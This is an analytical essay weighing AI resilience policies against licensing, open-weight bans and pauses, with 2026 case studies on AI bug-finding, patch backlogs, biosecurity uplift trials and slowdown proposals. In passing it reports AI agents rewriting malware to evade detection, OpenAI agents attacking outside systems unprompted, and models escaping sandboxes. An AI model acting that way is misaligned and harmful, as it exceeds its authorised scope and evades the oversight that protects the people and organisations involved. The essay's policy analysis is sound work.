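Funding for resilience is small compared with spending on AI. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, and the UK government's AI Security Institute offered grants totaling up to £4 million. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, so its contribution could be much larger, depending on how it divides the money.

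### Attempts to measure resilience

A government that relies on resilience needs to know how much of it the country has. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm), its capacity to cope with a shock right away, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the assessment would cover how heavily the country relies on digital services, how many security professionals it has, and how many more it is training.

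Applying the framework to Australia using public data showed room for improvement in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce, among other things, but did not establish whether the country was resilient enough. Nobody had defined an adequate level of resilience, and no comparable scores were available for other countries. Much of the data was out of date or consisted of rankings, which show only how a country compares with others.

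The trial covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's defenses against it. A government could score very well on this version and still know nothing about its exposure to loss of control, the danger that worries the program's main opponents.

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework for companies that deploy AI agents, systems that can plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They chose 16 indicators and searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence of each. They found the strongest evidence for resilience measures that also helped Microsoft sell products, such as security tools and controls on what an agent may access. The evidence was weaker for commitments that could hurt its business, including fixed limits on dangerous capabilities,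 emergency shutdowns, remedies for people harmed and public reports of incidents.

That pattern makes commercial sense, but it comes from one company's public documents. Microsoft may do things it has not disclosed, or fail to do things it has promised. Simons and colleagues also leave to future research whether companies with better results have fewer or less serious incidents.

Showing that resilience measures work is even harder. Bengio and colleagues find that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Research on natural disasters and public health suggests that preparation reduces damage and speeds up recovery, but there is little evidence specific to AI. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan advised on it, so this criticism does not come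 from opponents of their program.

*AI as Normal Technology* objects to restrictions based on unproven forecasts, yet its main defense, resilience, is largely unproven against AI. Defenders of the paper can reply that many parts of resilience have worked against human attackers, and that a mistaken investment in hospital security does less harm than a mistaken ban. This is a good reason to build resilience, but a weaker reason to rely on it instead of restrictions.

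### When the state is weak

A program that depends on many competent institutions may fail if the government is incompetent. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this about the United States, where they think the government has been weakened by decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. Gandhi and colleagues treat weak state capacity as a source of vulnerability in its own right, and suggest measuring state capacity by tax revenue and the impartiality of public services, among other things.

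The protection that several defenses provide depends on how they are combined. Suppose there are four, each of which works half the time, independently of the others. An attack gets through about 6% of the time if any one of them can stop it, but about 94% of the time if all four have to work.

Email filters, browser protections and staff training can compensate for one another's failures, but recovery in one system often depends on recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail. Defenses that depend on the same underfunded government are also likely to fail together, which removes much of the benefit of having several.

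Incomplete resilience is still useful, since a school with good backups is safer even if the next school has none. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with restrictions on who can obtain powerful AI, which a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat. A weak government may also enforce restrictions poorly, so it would be unfair to compare resilience in practice with a perfect licensing system. But political deadlock does more damage to resilience, because resilience needs thousands of organizations to improve, while one president can order a restriction.

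Time is a bigger problem because Marchant and Stevens report that many major US regulations take six to eight years to complete, while Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments can act faster when they plan for revision. In 1990, for example, California's air regulator required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles but promised to review the program every two years, and it eventually relaxed the program. Kapoor and Narayanan are also open to companies testing models before release, which could give defenders more time to prepare.

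Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers do not invest heavily in resilience, they will have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. They see this as a reason to repair the normal process of government. A reader who accepts the warning but doubts that the repairs will come in time could conclude that governments should start designing those measures now.

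## How resilience fares in cybersecurity and biosecurity

Kapoor and Narayanan are most concrete about resilience when they discuss cyberattacks and biological attacks, which they cover in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Cybersecurity should be the easier case for them because defenders can use the same AI as attackers and software is fairly easy to repair. Events in 2026 tested both advantages.

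### What older bug-finding tools suggest

The argument starts with tools much older than today's language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead the program down each path in its code. Both can find exploitable flaws on a scale that people cannot match, so Kapoor and Narayanan call them "superhuman". Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing, and the security industry paid for most of the work.

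Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society can probably cope with AI bug-finding too, without extraordinary restrictions. They acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough. When self-spreading malicious programs first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage.

The history of fuzzers is good evidence about finding flaws but much weaker evidence about the later steps of an attack. After a fuzzer finds a crash, someone still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, write the attack, choose victims and move through their networks. Language models can help with all of these steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the greater danger comes from AI speeding up the whole sequence, not from AI producing exploits in bulk.

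### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the largest attempt so far to put defenders ahead of attackers. The company withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it thought no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them.

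According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

None of the partners named above is a school, a hospital or a power company, which are among the organizations that worry Kapoor and Narayanan most. Anthropic reasoned that fixing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it, but it protects them only once they install the fix. The company expanded the project in early June (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* puts the expansion at about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, with a focus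 on sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another program into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The wider access was a real improvement, but a few hundred organizations are a tiny share of those at risk, and a small-town school district is unlikely to have anyone who could act on the results.

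Glasswing fits the resilience program only partly. It helps defenders adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, but by keeping the model from everyone else. No government ordered this restriction, so it is very different from the licensing they oppose, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They still call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant program "important but insufficient", partly because open-weight models are only months behind. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws they have found.

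### Repairs fall behind discovery

The problem is clearest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

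Six months later the backlog was larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger where Anthropic records its findings. On November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

Those figures overstate the problem, because many of the findings are candidates that no person has checked and the ledger misses some repairs. A later Anthropic tally, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on November 30, counts 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects as patched, or about one in eight, which is still slow. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow 30 days before it discloses serious flaws, which will add pressure on maintainers who were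 already struggling with 90.

Some of the flaws also matter less than the headlines suggested. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says Anthropic releases too little detail for others to check its claims, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos gave defenders less extra time than Anthropic thought.

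Glasswing accounts for a small part of a much larger surge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, collected the figures for all software:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,849 |
| Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half) |
| Flaws flagged for urgent patching | | Little growth |

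The last row is the most favorable to Kapoor and Narayanan, since it suggests that most of the additional flaws are not ones that attackers want. Similarly, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic. But the count would also be low if most of Anthropic's findings were still secret. Secrecy may not last, because other people are finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and some of the next finders may be criminals.

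### When the repair breaks something

Fast patching has its own dangers. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's office software, several large banks and a classified network at the US National Security Agency all had outages or slowdowns within days of one another, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the country for more than four hours. Many people suspected an attack. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that officials found no evidence of an attack, and that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees at least partly blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

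The stated causes only partly support that explanation. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) traces the grounded flights to maintenance rather than a security patch: workers were replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Microsoft blamed a bug in a July update. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, but neither explanation shows whether AI-found flaws were involved.

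The outages do show how badly old systems cope with change, whatever the reason for it. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle as AI keeps finding serious flaws in computer systems not designed for today's threats. This is awkward for the resilience program, under which hospitals and power companies would patch much more often, because a failed update can do the most harm there.

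The US government has tried to help organizations decide what to fix first through a coordination program called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, though it could help set priorities. Meanwhile, the government has cut the staff and budget of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, weakening part of what the resilience program depends on just as the need for it grew.

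### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers have not needed a model like Mythos. The cyberattacks that Anthropic describes disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 all used its less powerful models. In one case, a group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defense companies. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product stopped detecting it.

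Criminals also got faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. At another company, they went from first access to bulk theft in only hours.

These cases count against the program's reliance on filters and monitoring. Each new detection rule used to slow attackers because they had to rebuild their tools. If agents do the rebuilding, attackers lose little time, while defenders have to keep writing new rules. Defenses that do not depend on recognizing particular software, such as limiting what each account can access, should hold up better.

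A free tool can also help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. In November the FBI warned that criminals were using an open-source AI program, designed to test companies' security, to attack organizations around the world. Fuzzers were also free, but unlike this program they could not carry out the break-in. Laila (2026), in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages*, quotes the bureau as saying that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The bureau also said the program lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) notes the FBI's concern that human defenders may be unable to keep up.

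None of this measures the offense-defense balance directly. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, which suggests that restricted access and stronger safeguards helped. Successful defense is even harder to count, though there are anecdotes, such as a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. So far, attackers seem to have used AI to speed up their attacks almost immediately, while defenders have gained a long list of flaws to fix. The balance may still shift toward defense as they work through the list, as Anthropic expects. But the list keeps growing, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's newest model is even better at finding flaws.

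### From information to a biological weapon

Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to biological attacks. AI may make information easier to obtain, but an attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and skills learned through practice. Governments can obstruct attackers at these later steps without controlling AI development.

| What an attacker needs | Possible defenses |
|---|---|
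| Information | Safeguards and monitoring by AI developers |
| Materials | Screening of DNA orders; tracking of dangerous materials |
| Equipment | Checks on who can use specialized laboratories |
| Practical skill | Tests in which trusted experts look for ways AI could replace it |
| A population without protection | Early warning, medical stockpiles, vaccines |

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes the measures on materials and the expert tests, and suggests using AI to judge the risk of new compounds. The other entries supply the rest of the sequence.

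Screening DNA orders is probably the most important of these measures. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan want from a defense. But a buyer whom one company turns away can try another, so the protection depends heavily on the least careful supplier.

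Kapoor and Narayanan ask for better screening without specifying whether the law should require it. A legal requirement would fit poorly with their own definition of extraordinary intervention, because it would be precautionary and would restrict suppliers and customers who had done nothing wrong. They can fairly answer that the burden is small and that a law passed in the normal way would not meet their third criterion. Even so, accepting such a law means accepting that a government may restrict innocent people before anyone has been hurt, if the possible harm is bad enough and the burden small enough. Supporters of limits on AI models make the same argument, and disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan only about how large the burden would be.

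### What novices managed in a laboratory

The program assumes that a lack of practical skill holds attackers back even when they have good information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters turned off. The others had only the internet.

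AI did not significantly change the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if people mainly needed to see how the tasks are done rather than read about them.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data that AI multiplied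 success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

AI had a much clearer effect on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI makes information easier to obtain while laboratory work remains difficult.

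But the trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help. They are more than a year newer, they are better at biology, and people have more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially once developers combine models with tools that automate laboratory work. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so in that respect its participants had an easier task than a real attacker would.

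Developers have been less confident than the trial might suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds, a lower one for known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

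Novices may not be the main danger, either. Anthropic's investigators also found attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, including, according to WDBO, an attempt to make a virus more harmful. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before their release, calls them "chilling" and describes the attempts as state-sponsored. A government already has laboratories and trained staff, and may be able to make its own DNA. The later steps that stop a novice would hardly slow it down, and information could be what it lacks. In these cases, the defense that worked was the developer's own monitoring, the part of the sequence that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on least. Monitoring would not have worked on a model the attackers had downloaded.

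### People cannot be patched

Biological harm is slower to contain and harder to reverse than harm from software flaws, though Kapoor and Narayanan write that "the same analysis applies to biosecurity". A hospital can restore lost records from a backup, but it can't bring back patients who have died. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can sometimes fix it within days and send the fix to millions of computers. Even overloaded open-source maintainers took only about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw once they got to it. For a new disease, scientists have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then health workers have to reach people who are willing to take it.

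Sharing attack tools also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A program's owner can use the same fuzzer as an attacker to find weaknesses and repair them. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous can help a vaccine researcher, but only at the start of a long process, and an attacker can act before that process ends.

This makes it much harder to accept a rough transition. The internet survived its years of teenage hackers, and the security industry learned from them. A comparable period of learning in biology might include an epidemic. A deliberately released pathogen is the kind of serious, irreversible harm for which Marchant and Stevens favored precaution. Stockpiles and early warning would still save lives, but most of the protection has to come before the release, from suppliers refusing orders and developers noticing suspicious requests.

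## The case against licensing, open-weight limits and pauses

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not keep the most capable AI away from nearly everyone for long. They also object that such restrictions would reduce liberty and competition. But people might accept large losses of both to prevent a catastrophe such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, because preparation can save only some of the victims. The case against restrictions therefore depends heavily on whether they would work.

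### Why restrictions wear out

The Knight Institute essay of 2025 gives three examples of nonproliferation: export controls on hardware or software, licenses to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that such measures will not last, including what they added in May 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has five steps:

1. Researchers around the world already know how to build capable models.
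2. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building one.
3. Rivals, and especially governments, can match the best models within months.
4. A government that wants its restriction to keep working has to extend it to more and more people.
5. A society that relies on the restriction neglects its other defenses and is exposed when the restriction fails.

The claim about knowledge is only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many organizations share their complete code, data and training methods. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, and Kapoor is a senior fellow there, so it had little reason to understate how much developers share. The information needed to build a leading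 model is harder to get than the essay suggests. This hardly matters for misuse, because someone who can download the finished model doesn't need to build one.

The evidence on cost is stronger. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. This is the price of using a model rather than training one, though many of the same improvements lower both. Staying at the frontier, however, is probably getting more expensive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the newsletter's November 11 issue that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

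Narayanan and Kapoor expect these measures to become "draconian" because enforcement would have to tighten as the computation needed for a given capability falls. As a hypothetical example, suppose a law requires a license for any training run above a certain amount of computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to lower the threshold to a third of its original level after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. A rule that at first applied to a few giant companies would by then apply to smaller firms and university laboratories, and inspectors would have far more data centers to watch.

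The government could instead leave the threshold alone and license only the largest new models. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would let last year's capabilities spread. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, so older capabilities matter as much as new ones for misuse. Loss of control is different if it requires an AI more capable than any before it, because such an AI would appear first at one of a few frontier developers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malicious actors can ignore licensing requirements. This is true of criminals but not of large companies, which regulators can easily find and which have a great deal to lose. Their enforcement argument is therefore much stronger against restrictions meant to stop misuse than against restrictions meant to keep a few companies from losing control of their AI.

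Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of US encryption policy. The government once used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. The government eventually gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But court rulings and executive decisions ended the controls, so the episode shows at least as much about their legitimacy as about whether they could have worked. A frontier model is also much larger than an encryption algorithm, although it is easy to copy once its weights are public.

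### How far behind open-weight models are

How much time a restriction can gain depends on how quickly freely available models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on December 3 by taking an open-weight model's score on a common scale and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Other analysts have used narrower measures.

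| Source | What it compares | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

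Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice their overall lag, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that publicly available AI trails the frontier by "at most a few months". They are right that the gap is months rather than years, but the difference between three months and six matters considerably to defenders.

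Any single figure for the lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag had grown by 29 days a month later because no better open model had appeared. Earlier releases started out 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), with no clear trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, since each benchmark reflects the time when it was designed. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that could see those models would have more warning than the table implies.

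The table also shows that an American ban on open-weight models could do little alone. The best ones are Chinese, and the best American one is about three months behind them. A ban would remove the weaker American models, but people outside US jurisdiction, and criminals within it, could still get the stronger Chinese ones online. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Kapoor and Narayanan think effective enforcement would also have to cover online access to capable closed models.

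Some supporters of open models have become less comfortable with them. In late October, after a wave of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October", *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treated the episode as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. Lambert also took reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign of "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. A wave of newly disclosed flaws does not by itself show whether open-weight models made things worse, since closed models find flaws too.

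### Uranium and chips

Governments have restricted nuclear weapons for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize that this took an international inspection agency, a treaty, continuous diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think the restrictions were at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

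People who favor restrictions can reply that advanced chips and very large data centers are AI's equivalents of uranium. Few companies can make the chips, and a data center big enough to train a frontier model needs so much power and cooling that it is difficult to hide. The hardware is also very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and Stewart cites research that finds China more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has "no equivalent" is therefore too strong, but chips differ from uranium in ways that matter for enforcement.

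| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What it is needed for | A nuclear bomb, unless the builder has plutonium, which is also hard to make | Training a frontier model, and running it at scale |
| Making another copy | Takes more uranium | Costs almost nothing once someone has the weights |
| Amount needed over time | Changes little | Falls for any given capability |
| Peaceful use | Mostly at lower enrichment, which inspectors can measure | The same chips, in the same buildings |

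Chips are a fairly good bottleneck before a model is trained and a weaker one afterward. They are still somewhat useful then because running thousands of copies of a stolen model takes a lot of hardware.

The results so far suggest that a shortage of computing power only weakly limits even the training of models. With roughly a seventh of the American share of computing power, China has produced an open-weight model about three months behind the best public American one. Chinese developers might be level without the shortage, or American developers might have much better models that they have not released. But if a sevenfold difference in hardware produces a lag of months, a government that wanted a lag of years would need far tighter controls. Smugglers also evade the existing controls, and Stewart describes trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through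 Malaysia.

A restriction can be useful even if some people get around it. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the nonproliferation treaty took effect in 1970, but most people still think the treaty was worth having. It slowed the spread of the weapons and kept the number of nuclear states small. Slowing the spread is less useful for AI, though, because a single company that publishes its model's weights makes them available to everyone, while a country that builds a few bombs does not automatically share them.

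Kapoor and Narayanan have softened their position on export controls. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, and listed export controls as their first example of it. In May 2026 they called the American controls on chips "a modest intervention" over which reasonable people can disagree. The statements are compatible, since a policy can be a mild form of nonproliferation, but the later one makes their rejection of nonproliferation less categorical than it sounded in 2025. They defend the controls as an ordinary way for a country to protect its lead in innovation, and consider them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

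Export controls can also expand. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had gone offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, during two months in which the Trump administration restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned of something close to this in May. They asked supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict AI researchers' travel. Without a stated limit, they expected demands for government power to keep growing with AI's capabilities.

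### When the barrier fails

Even a restriction that works for years may fail suddenly. A thief could leak a model's weights, a technique for aligning models could stop working, or an adversary could learn to train its own model. Suppose, for illustration, that a barrier has a 10% chance of failing each year. It would have about a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. Kapoor and Narayanan compare relying on such a barrier to living below a dam, where a break will do more damage if nobody has built other defenses.

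Restrictions would also make AI systems more uniform. If regulators allow only a few companies to build powerful models, most applications will run on those companies' models, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can use it against every application that runs on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which did so much damage because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They add that if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

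These are real weaknesses, but the comparison with a dam assumes that restrictions displace other defenses. Flood planners have seen this effect with levees, which encourage people to build houses on the land behind them. The evidence in AI is mixed. Project Glasswing restricted a dangerous model while helping defenders repair their software, and the project would have made no sense without the repairs. The narrow access to models for safety research is also partly a matter of policy, since a license could require a company to give outside researchers access.

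Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to product design. They distinguish between central control, by governments and model developers, and control near the point of use, by the organizations and people who run a system. They argue that centralizing control can create the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a model that reads users' private data to judge their requests gains independence and reach. This is a good objection to that design, but it does not apply to every measure they call nonproliferation. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which they also include, reduces the model's power.

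### What a delay is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan write that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the urgent priority is to use that time to build resilience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI model can break into a set of computer systems, and its developer's restrictions keep it from attackers for six months. If defenders halve the number of exposed systems every three months, a quarter will still be exposed when attackers get the model, compared with all of them if defenders do nothing.

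More generally, if the number of exposed systems halves every *h* months and the delay lasts *L* months, the share still exposed at the end is (1/2)^(*L*/*h*). This depends only on the ratio of *L* to *h*, so doubling the delay reduces that share as much as doubling the speed of repair. The table also includes a slower pace of repair, loosely based on the open-source projects in Anthropic's November tally, which had patched about one flaw in eight.

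| Pace of repair | Exposed after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what remains every three months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| An eighth of what remains every six months | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If repair is fast, the overall lag of about three months leaves half of the systems unrepaired, while the cybersecurity lag of about six months leaves a quarter. If repair is slow, even a one-year lag accomplishes little. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's priority on resilience, because delay is useless without repairs, but it also gives them a reason to want delay. They partly accept this, since they rank voluntary testing before release as one of the less extraordinary interventions on their scale.

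The model overstates defenders' advantage in at least one respect. It assumes that attackers cannot exploit a flaw until they have a model as good as the one that found it, but a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, the same open-weight model that trails by six to seven months, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. It studied patches that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. Once a patch is public, defenders' safety depends on how soon they install it. Attackers may need much less than six months to exploit the flaw, while a school may take much longer than that to install the patch.

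### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Unlike licensing and bans on open weights, which limit who may have powerful AI, a pause limits how fast anyone may build it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a pause for many of the same reasons they oppose those measures, above all that it would need unprecedented international coordination. They also doubt that it would address the danger, because they expect harm to come mainly from deployment and so do not regard the speed of progress in AI methods as directly relevant. A long pause would also cut off some of what developers learn from how people use their products.

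Licensing gained support inside the AI industry during 2026. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something close to it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei replying to such critics that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

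In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter about slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they had not just asked their own employers to slow down. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows alone loses ground to the others, so each keeps going. Promises to slow down don't solve this problem if nobody can tell whether companies are keeping them. The employees therefore asked for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

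Amodei's essay of September 2026 tried to supply a plan. Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
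2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination may be illegal without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under "pacing", as Amodei uses the term, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan would not rely on promises alone, because the evaluators could see whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit. Bank regulators already do something similar when they place supervisors inside banks, as they sometimes do.

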